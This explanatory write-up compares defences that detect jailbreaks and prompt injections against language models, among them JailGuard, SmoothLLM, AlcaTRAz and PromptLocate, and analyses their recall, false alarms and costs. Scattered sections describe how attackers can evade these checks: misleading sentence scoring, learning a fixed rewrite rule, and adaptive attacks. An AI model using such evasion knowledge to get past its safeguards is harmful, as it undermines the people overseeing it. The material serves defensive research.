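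| Divergence | 86.14% | 86.10% | 13.8% |
| Vote on refusal keywords | 73.82% | 41.80% | 4.8% |
| Refusal keywords in one randomly chosen answer | 72.64% | 40.45% | 5.9% |

Divergence doubles the vote's recall but nearly triples its false alarm rate. Divergence's 12-point lead in accuracy depends on the large share of attacks in the test set, 40%. With the same recall and false alarm rates, the vote would be more accurate if attacks made up less than about 17% of traffic, as they do in almost any real service. A developer might still prefer divergence, because a missed attack can do far more damage than a blocked question.

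Most of the extra recall comes from injections. Pooling the published results for each kind of attack gives:

| Detector | Jailbreaks flagged | Injections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, swap edits | 81.4% | 8.6% |
| JailGuard | 87.6% | 84.6% |

An operator who worries only about jailbreaks would therefore gain about six points of recall from JailGuard but get more than twice as many false alarms.

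The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, keeping SmoothLLM's edits but judging the answers by divergence. Recall rose to between 83% and 87%, about double what voting achieved. But the false alarm rate rose to 23% with insert edits, 27% with patch edits and 36% with swap edits, and with swap edits overall accuracy fell from 74.33% to 72.32%. SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, whereas JailGuard's basic character edits change each character with a probability of 0.5%. Heavy editing also changes the answers to ordinary prompts, which increases divergence but doesn't affect a vote on refusals as long as the model keeps answering.

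### How many variants to make

Extra copies can weaken a vote if each edit rarely breaks the attack, but comparison needs only one disagreement to detect it. With six copies and a 30% chance that each edit breaks the attack, a vote usually fails, but there is an 88% chance that the attack succeeds on some copies and fails on others. Adding copies therefore almost always raises the recall of comparison.

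Using more copies also raises the risk of false alarms. JailGuard compares 28 pairs of answers with N = 8 copies and 496 pairs with N = 32, and a single pair can trigger the alarm. Suppose each answer to an ordinary question has a 2% chance of being very different from the rest. The chance of getting at least one such answer is then 15% in a set of eight and 48% in a set of 32.

Zhang and colleagues found both effects when they varied N from 2 to 32 on 1,000 text prompts. JailGuard's recall rose from 66.25% to 100%, but for most operators accuracy peaked somewhere between 6 and 14 variants and then fell. One example asks whether Antarctica lies at the North or South Pole. More than 70% of the variants got the same plain sentence in reply, but with more variants the model sometimes gave the right answer in quite different words. The divergence reached 0.11, and JailGuard flagged the question.

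JailGuard recommends eight variants by default and four to six where resources are limited. Even with two variants, its recall exceeded SmoothLLM's best at any number of copies, which was 55.25%.

### What a verdict costs

The model took one to two seconds to answer each variant and used about 450 paid tokens. Eight variants use 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost about one US cent at GPT-3.5 prices. If the developer can run all eight in one batch, the wait remains one to two seconds, but the batch needs more memory. In a simulation on MiniGPT-4, an open model that also takes images, eight inputs added 3.95 GB to the 15.68 GB that the model already occupied, or about 25%.

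JailGuard costs a cent per prompt, harmless or not, so a service that handles a million prompts a day would spend about $10,000 a day on checking them. JailGuard also runs before the application's own call to the model, so a prompt that passes needs a ninth answer unless the developer reuses one of the eight from the check.

Zhang and colleagues recommend running the variants on the same model that the application uses, since an attack that works on one model may fail on another. A cheaper model would save money, but a much weaker one gives erratic answers to complex prompts, which raises false alarms. The stronger GPT-4o improved detection by 2% to 13%, depending on the operator, on a sample of 100 attacks, but it cost more than twice as much as GPT-3.5.

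### Open-ended requests

JailGuard treats disagreement between answers as a sign of attack, so it has trouble with requests that have no single right answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Suggest some names for a friendly group in telegram". A model may offer entirely different names each time, even if the wording never changes, so a large divergence need not come from an attack or from the edits.

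Short answers probably make this worse. Two long essays on the same subject use many of the same words, so their averaged word vectors are close together, but two lists of five invented names may have no words in common.

Zhang and colleagues call such requests the main cause of JailGuard's false alarms. They also estimate that JailGuard would reach 95.89% accuracy if it correctly judged every prompt that at least one of its operators judges correctly alone. Every operator misjudges the other 410 or so of the 10,000 prompts, which include some attacks as well as the open-ended requests. JailGuard raised about 830 false alarms, so requests whose answers always diverge can explain at most half of them. The others came from ordinary prompts that pass with one operator but fail with the mixture, and some of these may also be open-ended to a lesser degree.

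The rate of false alarms depends on the application. A service that answers factual questions might see a rate below 13.8%, while a tool for brainstorming or writing fiction could see a much higher one. The researchers suggest filtering out open-ended requests in advance, but they did not build such a filter. It would need to resist attack, because a prompt wrongly classed as open-ended would skip the check. Another option is to send the unaltered prompt several times as a control, and flag it only if the answers to the altered copies diverge more than the answers to the control copies do. This would roughly double the computation.

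### Results outside the original test

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reimplemented JailGuard and ran it on two models that take images as well as text, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 76.2% | 86.0% | 35.3% |
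| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.1% | 64.1% | 51.9% |

On Qwen, a randomly chosen attack had only a 44% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random scoring would give 50%, so changing the threshold could not have fixed the problem.

Some of JailGuard's failures are specific to images. It rotates pictures, which can change the correct answer to a question about a photograph. Other failures come from the divergence measure and would apply equally to text. Some attacks succeeded on every variant, so the answers agreed and JailGuard let the attacks through. In another case, a compliant answer and a refusal shared a long opening passage, and their averaged vectors were nearly the same. JailGuard also flagged a harmless request to read a blurred image because the answers gave slightly different strings of letters.

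The researchers caution that their configuration may not have been the best. Their description also omits the rule for unanimous refusals, which could account for some of the missed attacks. Even so, the results suggest that the threshold and operators chosen for GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4 don't transfer safely to other models.

More recent detectors raise far fewer false alarms on their own test data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. Its harmless test prompts differ from JailGuard's, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gap between about 2% and JailGuard's 13.8% is large.

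A low false-alarm rate on one kind of text does not guarantee a low rate on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors that guard agents against injected instructions. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in two standard agent tests. JailGuard's ordinary prompts were questions and instructions like those people type into a chatbot, so its 13.8% rate is a poor guide to how often it would interrupt an agent that reads database records or booking confirmations.

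## Punctuation insertion and other random character edits

JailGuard needs edits that break an attack in at least one of eight copies of the prompt without changing the answers to an ordinary question. Of its eight text operators, punctuation insertion disturbs ordinary prompts least but misses the most attacks. Both results probably occur because the marks go between words and leave every word intact.

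### How punctuation insertion works

Zhang and colleagues took their punctuation-insertion operator from the data-augmentation method of Karimi and colleagues, which scatters up to one mark for every three words. The programming library langml includes a version of this operator.

1. Split the text into words wherever there is a space.
2. Draw a whole number between 1 and roughly 30% of the word count.
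3. Pick that many words at random.
4. Put a randomly chosen mark before each of them, and join everything up again with single spaces.

A nine-word request can therefore receive up to three marks:

- Before: Please book a table for four on Friday evening.
- After: Please ! book a table ; for four on , Friday evening.

A person can ignore the marks because every word is still there and correctly spelled. The model receives three extra tokens, and every word after the first mark moves one to three places to the right, which can change the answer. The words normally keep their usual tokens because the marks have spaces around them, but a mark in the middle of "table" would split the word into unfamiliar pieces.

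Karimi and colleagues limited insertions to one punctuation mark for every three words because they feared that more noise would hurt the model, but they didn't test other limits. Within that limit, adding one punctuated copy of each training sentence raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 91.10% to 91.76%, while adding a copy made by replacing, swapping or deleting words lowered it to 90.99%.

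JailGuard's version may differ in detail. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many marks to insert, but their printed example has nine in about ninety words. Some are adjacent, which never happens under langml's rule. Under Karimi and colleagues' rule, a prompt of that length would receive one to thirty marks, with each number equally likely.

Punctuation marks may affect a model more than they affect a reader. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) blanked out tokens in the later layers of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model still answered questions well with every token blanked out except the full stops and question marks, but did badly with only those marks blanked out. Two newer models, DeepSeek and Gemma, depended on the marks in fewer layers. The experiment removed information from existing punctuation without adding any marks, so it doesn't show how much a stray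 full stop would disturb an answer.

### The other operators and their doses

JailGuard's three other character operators go through the prompt one character at a time and act on each with a probability of 0.5%. Random insertion adds the string "[Mask]" after the character. Random replacement overwrites the character and the next five with "[Mask]", so the prompt's length stays the same. Zhang and colleagues describe random deletion as removing one character at a time, but every deletion in their printed example removes six.

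SmoothLLM edits 10% of the characters and uses a single random character for each edit. On a prompt of 540 characters, or about ninety words, the doses compare as follows:

| Operator | Effect of one edit | Average number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation insertion (up to one mark per three words) | Adds a mark between words | 15.5 |
| JailGuard, random insertion | Adds "[Mask]", usually inside a word | 2.7 |
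| JailGuard, random replacement | Overwrites six characters | 2.7 |
| JailGuard, random deletion | Removes one character, or six | 2.7 |
| SmoothLLM, insert | Adds one random character | 54 |
| SmoothLLM, swap | Replaces one character | 54 |

Punctuation insertion adds about 16 characters without breaking any words. JailGuard's random insertion adds about as many but breaks two or three words. SmoothLLM breaks far more. A 10% swap leaves a five-letter word intact only about 59% of the time, so roughly four words in ten contain an error.

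On short prompts, JailGuard's per-character operators often change nothing. Each variant of the 41-character question about the museum's opening hours would have an 81% chance of being unchanged, and all eight would be unchanged 19% of the time. This protects short questions from false alarms but also helps short attacks escape detection. Punctuation insertion, by contrast, always adds at least one mark.

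### What punctuation insertion catches and misses

The table gives the share of attacks that JailGuard flagged when it used each character operator alone, with GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 as the target. The prompt counts and pooled figures are calculated from the percentages Zhang and colleagues published. Two other kinds of jailbreak had only eleven prompts in total.

| Attack | Prompts | Punctuation insertion | Random insertion | Random deletion | Random replacement |
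|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates collected from the web | 939 | 55.3% | 57.5% | 73.2% | 68.8% |
| Attacks on known gaps in safety training | 672 | 60.9% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| TAP (a language model rewrites the request) | 253 | 56.5% | 68.4% | 65.6% | 70.4% |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 94 | 64.9% | 78.7% | 76.6% | 89.4% |
| GPTFuzz (a program varies templates) | 31 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
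| Prompt injections, five kinds pooled | 2,000 | 73.9% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

Punctuation insertion did worst on long templates. Zhang and colleagues explain that marks scattered at random don't affect a template's overall meaning. If a prompt spends several paragraphs describing a character for the model to play, the description is just as clear with thirty stray commas in it. They write that punctuation insertion had the lowest detection rate of all their operators on such attacks. This is true of the web templates, but on GPTFuzz random insertion caught one prompt fewer than punctuation insertion did.

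Across the columns, broken words seem to matter more than added characters. Replacement and deletion, which destroy text, caught 75.2% and 73.5% of the 2,000 jailbreaks. Random insertion, which splits words but keeps all their letters, caught 65.4%, and punctuation insertion caught 57.5%.

Even this figure may overstate how well punctuation insertion works. A model can comply with a jailbreak on one run and refuse it on the next, and JailGuard would flag that disagreement even if the prompt were unedited. The published comparison has no row for unaltered copies, so it's unclear how many of these detections the added punctuation caused.

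Detection rates varied more across the injections. Punctuation insertion flagged 44.5% of those that append an instruction to the text, but 95.1% of those that combine several techniques. The other three character operators also flagged at least 94% of the combined attacks, so these attacks seem easy to disrupt with any random character edit.

Zhang and colleagues expected punctuation to disturb gibberish suffixes, but their test set contains none. SmoothLLM's success against such suffixes doesn't show that punctuation insertion would work too. SmoothLLM can change any character, whereas punctuation insertion adds marks only at spaces, which a suffix may lack between words and symbols.

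### How well models read damaged text

Newer models can often read text with far more noise than any of these defences adds. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested a way to stop people from cheating in online exams by inserting invisible characters after every character of a question. A person saw normal text, but a model given the pasted question also received the invisible characters. In the lightest version, the word "the" became six tokens, three of them noise.

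On a set of school mathematics problems, inserting one invisible character after each visible one lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy only from 94.4% to 88.5%, and inserting three lowered it to 70.6%. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model, fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one and to 2.2% with three. Larger models in the same family consistently did better, and Llama models did very poorly.

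The type of noise mattered as well as the amount. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when Zhuo and colleagues used the same invisible character throughout, but only 2.2% when they drew at random from 256 different ones. JailGuard uses the same "[Mask]" every time, while SmoothLLM draws from 100 characters. This repetition, and not only the lower rate of edits, may make JailGuard's noise easier for a model to ignore.

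Visible characters did more harm than invisible ones. Inserting the letter A after every character cut accuracy to 3.2%, a larger drop than inserting two As caused. The tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, often merged a single A with its neighbours into one token. When the researchers forced it to treat every character separately, the anomaly disappeared. The damage an edit does therefore depends partly on how it changes the tokens, not only on how many characters it alters.

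The same density of noise reduced accuracy more on long prompts. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems when one invisible character followed each visible one. When the researchers put a long passage of irrelevant background before each problem and added noise to that too, it solved only 5.2%. Without noise, the background lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Heavy editing could therefore be a particular problem for people who paste in whole documents.

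Ordinary typing errors do less damage, though how much depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that 10% noise barely changed Qwen's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from around 40% on clean text to around 27% at 70% noise. These results may not hold for other kinds of noise, since *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) argues that existing tests give little evidence on whether different corruptions have the same effects.

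A model that reads noisy text well still answers ordinary users correctly after their prompts are edited, which reduces false alarms. But a model that can recover a mathematics problem from text that is half noise can also recover a role-play with a few broken words. This suggests that light character edits will catch fewer fluent jailbreaks as models improve. The small trial in which GPT-4o detected attacks better than GPT-3.5 is evidence against this. GPT-4o may have done better because a better-trained model refuses sooner once a disguise starts to fail.

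### Retokenisation and random dropping

Two related defences alter the tokens more directly. Randomised retokenisation changes how the tokeniser splits the text, but not the text itself. Tokenisers normally follow fixed rules, so a given sentence always produces the same tokens. A randomised tokeniser sometimes splits a word into smaller pieces, so the model might receive "museum" as "mus" and "eum". Developers need control over the tokeniser to do this, so they cannot use it with models that accept only text through another company's interface.

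Zhuo and colleagues tested how an extreme version would affect ordinary users by giving each model the mathematics problems with every character as a separate token and no noise. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, but from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Randomised retokenisation splits only some words, so it should reduce a large model's accuracy even less.

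The same result suggests that retokenisation won't stop a fluent jailbreak. A model that can interpret a question split into single letters can presumably interpret a persuasive story split the same way. Retokenisation should work best against suffixes that a search program has fitted to one exact sequence of tokens.

Random dropping deletes parts of the prompt. A defence called RA-LLM asks the model to answer several copies, each with different parts missing, and rejects the prompt if too many answers are refusals. A shortened copy may lose the disguise but keep enough of the forbidden request for the model to recognise it. If each token has a 30% chance of being dropped, a 20-token suffix survives intact in fewer than one copy in a thousand, but a long role-play template can lose 30% of its words and still describe the same character.

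Dropping is also riskier for ordinary prompts. In "Which painkillers should I not take with alcohol?", a 30% dropping rate would remove the word "not" from about three copies in ten and reverse the question. Words that seem dispensable matter too. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that removing articles, commas and other common words consistently lowered scores on a broad knowledge exam and on a test of recall from long texts, even when the removed tokens were all irrelevant.

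### Where punctuation carries meaning

Punctuation insertion does little harm to prose, but a single added mark can change the meaning of other text, most clearly computer code. The line "return total / count" returns an average. Adding one semicolon gives "return ; total / count", which is still valid in both Python and JavaScript but returns nothing. A user who asks why a function fails would then get a diagnosis of the wrong program. The langml method can damage code even where it inserts no punctuation, because it splits text at whitespace and rejoins it with single spaces. This removes line breaks and indentation, which Python relies on.

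Punctuation insertion leaves most numbers intact, because it adds marks only at spaces and a decimal such as 2.5 contains none. It can cause errors when two numbers are next to each other. "Take 2 5 mg tablets" means two tablets of 5 mg, but a full stop between the numbers gives "Take 2 . 5 mg tablets", which can be read as a 2.5 mg dose. Operators that can edit any character are more dangerous for numbers. Swapping 10% of characters alters at least one character of "2.5" about 27% of the time, and may produce a different, plausible dose.

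Web addresses have no spaces, so inserted punctuation can't fall inside them. But the example from Zhang and colleagues attaches some marks to the preceding word, and an address that ends in a stray exclamation mark may not work. Swapping 10% of a prompt's characters would corrupt a 40-character address nearly every time.

Inserting punctuation causes problems when a prompt asks about the punctuation in quoted text. If someone asks a model to proofread a sentence, JailGuard would send eight versions with different errors and could receive eight different corrections.

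If a defense only compares variants, a damaged one can at worst cause a false alarm, but if it uses substitution or voting, the user may get an answer about the wrong dose or address. A developer could exempt code, numbers and addresses from editing, but an attacker could then hide instructions in the exempted text.

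## Targeted insertion: editing the sentences that seem to carry the attack

A few scattered edits leave a long role-play jailbreak intact, but an editing rate high enough to ruin it would also garble many ordinary prompts. JailGuard includes two operators meant to avoid this trade-off, targeted insertion and targeted replacement. Both edit heavily in the sentences that look most like the core of an attack and lightly everywhere else.

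### How the algorithm chooses its sentences

Zhang and colleagues developed the method by reading attacks that had got past the random operators. Many built an elaborate scene around an invented character and kept repeating the character's name and rules. Ordinary requests rarely repeat themselves like this, so the algorithm treats repetition as a sign of where the attack is. With the settings used in the experiments, it works as follows.

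1. Copy the prompt. The copy will become the variant.
2. Count how often each word occurs in the whole prompt.
3. Split the prompt into sentences.
4. Score each sentence by adding up the counts of its words: score(s) = Σ freq(w), summed over every word w in sentence s.
5. Mark the three sentences with the highest scores as important.
6. Go through the prompt one character at a time and draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each. Inside an important sentence, make an edit if the number is below 0.025. Elsewhere, make one only if it is below 0.005.

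The edits themselves are the same "[Mask]" insertions and replacements that the random versions make.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the invented character's name occurs 19 times, so each mention adds 19 to its sentence's score. A second name occurs eight times, so each mention adds eight. A sentence with two mentions of the first name and one of the second therefore gets 46 points from the names alone, and the algorithm marks it as important.

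Only the last step of targeted insertion involves chance, so a prompt's variants have different edits, but these concentrate on the same three sentences. If the scoring picks the wrong sentences, it does so for every variant.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 characters, 300 of them in its three top sentences. Targeted insertion makes on average 7.5 insertions in those sentences and 3.5 in the rest, 11 in total, whereas random insertion would make 5. Targeted insertion makes 1 + 4s times as many edits as random insertion, where s is the top sentences' share of the characters. In a 5,000-character template whose top sentences also hold 300 characters, it would make 31 edits against 25. The extra edits therefore matter less in long templates, although the top sentences still receive edits at five times the usual rate.

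### Aim and dose

Both targeted operators did better than their random versions on the 10,000 test prompts, with GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 as the target. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Operator | Accuracy | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 81.31% | 70.18% | 11.3% |
| Targeted insertion | 84.73% | 79.15% | 11.6% |
| Random replacement | 80.95% | 78.23% | 17.2% |
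| Targeted replacement | 82.02% | 84.23% | 19.5% |

Targeted insertion has the highest accuracy of JailGuard's eight single text operators. It caught about 360 more attacks than random insertion and raised only about 17 more false alarms. Targeted replacement caught even more attacks, but it flagged almost one in five ordinary prompts. The extra edits probably cause more false alarms with replacement because it destroys letters, while insertion keeps them all.

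Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to long attacks with complex templates, where word counts can locate the key passages. But the targeted operators also make more edits, and the published comparison does not separate the two effects. In the 1,000-character example, random insertion with a probability of 0.011 would have matched the number of edits and shown how much targeting adds. Zhang and colleagues also report better results on injections, but an injected instruction is usually too short to repeat many words, so the extra edits are the more likely cause there.

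The number of edits probably does not explain everything. SmoothLLM's heavy, evenly scattered insertions, when judged by divergence, caught only about four percentage points more of the attacks than targeted insertion and raised twice as many false alarms. This evidence is indirect because SmoothLLM's edits differ from JailGuard's in kind as well as in number.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a role-play jailbreak that SmoothLLM missed and JailGuard caught. SmoothLLM's edits disrupted the attack in only one of eight copies, so its vote let the prompt through. Targeted insertion put many masks into the key sentences. This example does not isolate the benefit of targeting either, because one refusal among eight answers would probably have been enough to trigger JailGuard's divergence test, whichever operator had caused it.

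### What the scoring rule favours

The scoring rule adds up word counts and does not divide by the length of the sentence, so long sentences have an advantage. It also counts every word. The published algorithm lists no step that removes common words such as "the", though the released code may contain one. A harmless role-play prompt of four sentences shows the effect of both choices:

| Sentence | Sum of counts | Average per word | Average, leaving out "the" |
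|---|---|---|---|
| You are Rosa, a museum guide. | 8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Rosa knows every painting. | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rosa never breaks character. | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Please write the text for the sign that stands by the door of the new room at the end of the hall on the second floor. | 70 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The last sentence scores highest by a wide margin, though it is the only one that does not mention the character. Seven of its 26 words are "the", and each "the" adds seven points. Neither averaging nor leaving out "the" fixes this by itself, and the last sentence still scores 21 points when only "the" is left out. It ranks lowest only when both changes are made.

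Roughly one word in twenty of ordinary English prose is "the", so a 500-word template would contain it about 25 times. The character's name may occur about as often in a real template, though in the example from Zhang and colleagues it occurred fewer times, 19.

These flaws do little harm on long jailbreak templates, because nearly every sentence belongs to the attack. Even a long sentence chosen for its many uses of "the" is likely to be part of the role-play. The flaws matter more when an instruction is hidden in a long document, where nearly every sentence is harmless. A short injected instruction will rarely be among the top three sentences, so the method edits it only at the base rate and heavily edits three harmless sentences instead.

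In a prompt of exactly three sentences, every sentence counts as important, so targeted insertion becomes random insertion at five times the usual rate. Zhang and colleagues note that a prompt should contain at least three sentences but do not say what the operator does with fewer. If it applied the higher rate to the 41-character question about the museum's opening hours, only 35% of variants would be unchanged, compared with 81% under random insertion.

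Inserting "[Mask]" more often in sentences marked important can help against injections in short texts. An injected instruction of 60 characters has a 78% chance of receiving at least one "[Mask]" in each variant if its sentence is marked important, but only a 26% chance otherwise. Its sentence is more likely to be marked important in a three-sentence email than in a ten-page report, so the same instruction is much more likely to be disturbed in the email. A single "[Mask]" may still not be enough to stop the model from following the instruction.

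### An attacker who misleads the score

An attacker who knows the selection rule can try to draw the heavy edits away from the attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that this helps the attacker little. The edits still fall at random, so the attacker cannot know where they will land, and if the heavy edits go to the wrong sentences, the rest of the prompt still receives edits at the ordinary rate. At worst, a targeted operator should perform like its random version.

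To test this, they took 200 attack prompts from their collection and added innocent text designed to attract the score. The table shows the share of prompts that JailGuard flagged:

| Operator | Original prompts | Prompts with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted insertion | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Random insertion | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Targeted replacement | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Random replacement | 82.0% | 80.0% |

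Targeted insertion missed three more prompts than before, and so did random insertion, which uses no score that the added text could distort. Targeted replacement missed 12 more, compared with four more for random replacement, so the added text probably did divert some of its edits. Both targeted operators still stayed four percentage points ahead of their random versions. If the added text had drawn all the heavy edits, that lead should have vanished. Some heavy edits may still have reached the attack, or those to the innocent text may have made the answers differ. The lead is only eight prompts in 200, so chance may also have contributed.

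The test covers only attackers who try to influence which sentences are chosen for editing. It leaves out attackers who search for wording that keeps working after random edits, which would threaten both the targeted and random operators. Zhang and colleagues wrote the added text once and did not refine it against the detector's verdicts. They also don't report checking that the altered prompts still worked on the undefended model. If the added text broke some of the attacks, the model may have refused every variant, which JailGuard flags as an attack. The sample contained only attacks, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

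### AlcaTRAz, a rewrite learned in advance

A defender can also learn from experience where to edit. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find a single set of edits that weakens many jailbreaks, then applied it unchanged to every prompt. Because this is substitution, it takes one call to the model instead of JailGuard's eight.

The rule consists of anchors, which are relative positions in the prompt, and an operation for each anchor. An anchor at 0.3 falls on token 60 of a 200-token prompt and on token 6 of a 20-token prompt. At each anchor, the program adds punctuation marks or similar symbols before the token, after it, or on both sides. It never splits a token, which should keep ordinary words readable. Anchors stay at least four tokens apart and away from the first and last 5% of the prompt, and the inserted material can add at most 60% to the prompt's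 length in tokens. The example in Reš and colleagues' paper adds eight marks to a five-word question, a far heavier insertion than JailGuard's.

Reš and colleagues found the rule by genetic programming, a search that imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random rules. In each generation it applied every rule to 230 training prompts, and a second language model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, scored each answer from 0 (no help with the harmful request) to 10 (full help). The best rules survived, and the program combined and mutated them to make new ones. After 105 generations, which took roughly 1.2 million calls to the target model, it kept the rule with the highest fitness:

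fitness = −(sum of the judge's scores) − 0.01 × (sum of the relative increases in length).

The penalty for length has little effect. Lengthening a prompt by the full 60% subtracts 0.006 points from the formula's result, while a one-point drop in the judge's score adds one point. The formula also has no term for ordinary requests, so their protection comes almost entirely from the limits on how much the rule may insert and where.

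The training prompts came from ten cybersecurity requests, each in its plain form and in 22 jailbroken forms. Reš and colleagues then tested the rule on 1,120 other harmful requests in the same 23 forms, using 33 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters. To measure how much the rule worsens answers for ordinary users, they also ran 1,120 questions from Quora. The judge's scale is reversed for these questions, so a high score means a full answer.

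The comparison included three other defences. RA-LLM drops random parts of the prompt, Llama Guard is a Meta model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and Goal Prioritization adds an instruction that puts safety ahead of helpfulness.

| Defence | Average score, harmful requests (lower is safer) | Answers scoring 8–10, harmful requests | Average score, ordinary questions (higher is better) |
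|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |

AlcaTRAz roughly halved the share of seriously harmful answers and lowered scores on ordinary questions by about 3%. Reš and colleagues also combined safety and usefulness in one number by adding the fall in the harmful score to the change in the ordinary score. By this measure, AlcaTRAz gained 1.90 points and RA-LLM 0.79, while the other two defences lost more than two points each. AlcaTRAz had the best result in 73.4% of model-attack pairings.

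The Llama Guard result deserves little weight. A score of 1.10 means that it blocked or spoiled almost every ordinary question, whereas *GuardrailAgent* tested Llama Guard 4 on its own harmless prompts and measured a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Reš and colleagues warn that their result may depend on thresholds and how they set up the model.

The effect also varied by attack. The median score fell from 9 to 2 for a cipher attack, but was still 8 under AlcaTRAz for an attack that finds its text by automated search. In a few cases, a model that had refused the original prompt gave some help after the edits, much as Phi-4 complied more often under SmoothLLM.

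Unlike JailGuard's targeted operators, AlcaTRAz ignores the words in a prompt. It inserts marks at the same relative positions in a role-play jailbreak and in a question about museums. The search may have learned positions where jailbreaks tend to be weak, or the result may come only from the large number of added marks. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their rule with the same amount of random insertion, a control that is also missing for targeted insertion. They left out SmoothLLM because they considered it nearly a variant of their own method, but including it would have helped show whether learned positions beat random ones.

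A fixed rule also lacks the unpredictability of random edits, so an attacker who learns the rule can work out exactly what text the model will receive. Reš and colleagues tested only attackers unaware of the defence and claim no protection against attackers who know about it. They cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks against SmoothLLM mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time, so randomness alone is not much protection either.

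### Finding the attack with a model's internals

Word counts are a crude guide to which part of a prompt changes a model's behaviour. A developer who can see inside the model can measure this more directly. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, look for the tokens that do most to make the model agree to a request. They take a stock opening for a compliant reply, y, and compute for each token

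influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. A large value means that a small change to that token would strongly affect how likely the model is to begin by agreeing. The method picks the tokens with the highest influence and, as IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* describes, shrinks their embeddings before the model answers, which weakens those words without deleting them.

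The influence score takes one query to compute. Hu and colleagues report that the method defended Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5 against several kinds of jailbreak while the models remained competent on ordinary questions. But it selects a fixed number of top tokens in every prompt, as JailGuard does with its top three sentences, so it also weakens words in harmless prompts. The method needs the model's gradients, so it can't be used on a model available only through another company's interface. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) applies the same score to retrieved documents, where it helps find answers that an attacker has planted.

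A classifier trained on a model's internal activations can also point to the harmful part of a prompt. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined jailbreaks that such a classifier missed when it read only the activations at the prompt's last token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's score for these prompts averaged 0.174 at the last token, while its highest score within the forbidden request averaged 0.998. Two other models showed the same pattern. These results cover only prompts that contain the original request word for word, which for Llama were 87 of the 250 missed prompts. Comparing the highest of many scores with a single score also widens the gap somewhat.

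JailGuard's word counts tend to find the story wrapped around a request, whereas the classifier finds the request itself. An edit that damages the story may lead the model to recognise the request and refuse it, while one that damages the request may only produce a confused answer. A developer who uses a classifier to target the edits would therefore probably do better to edit the text around the passage it highlights.

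### Finding instructions hidden in a document

An attacker can place an injected instruction in the middle of a sentence, so defences need a unit smaller than the sentence. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits a document wherever two neighbouring words have very different embeddings, meaning a cosine similarity below zero. The researchers chose this threshold using 556 test documents.

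The program then searches for the injected instruction with a detector, a 7-billion-parameter model that Jia and colleagues trained on both whole documents and fragments. Checking each fragment alone would miss instructions that the cuts have split, so the program finds the shortest opening stretch of the document that the detector flags. With 64 fragments, binary search takes about six checks to find the last fragment in that stretch, which triggers the flag. The program removes that fragment and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

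The detector often overlooks injected material that contains no instruction, such as a false review that the attacker wants the model to summarise. To find it, Jia and colleagues test whether the text after an injected instruction fits the rest of the document. They use a small language model, GPT-2, to compute

inconsistency = log P(later text | earlier clean text) − log P(later text | earlier clean text + suspect fragments).

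A positive value means that the suspect fragments make the later text less likely, which suggests that they don't belong. The program removes the shortest run of fragments that has a positive value and whose removal leaves a text the detector accepts. If no run meets both conditions, the program removes everything between that injected instruction and the next one.

Jia and colleagues report that their method was accurate on eight known kinds of injection and on eight attacks designed to evade it. The method clearly beat approaches that score each fragment by its effect on the model's answer. Those scores become less informative when an injection disrupts the model's work without making the model do what the attacker wanted.

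An application that can locate an injection exactly can delete it and process the clean text, without adding "[Mask]" strings to the rest of the document. This requires a trained detector, which can fail on kinds of injection that its training did not cover. JailGuard's word counts need no training, and a developer can add them to any model that accepts text.

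## Round-trip translation as a way of rewriting a prompt

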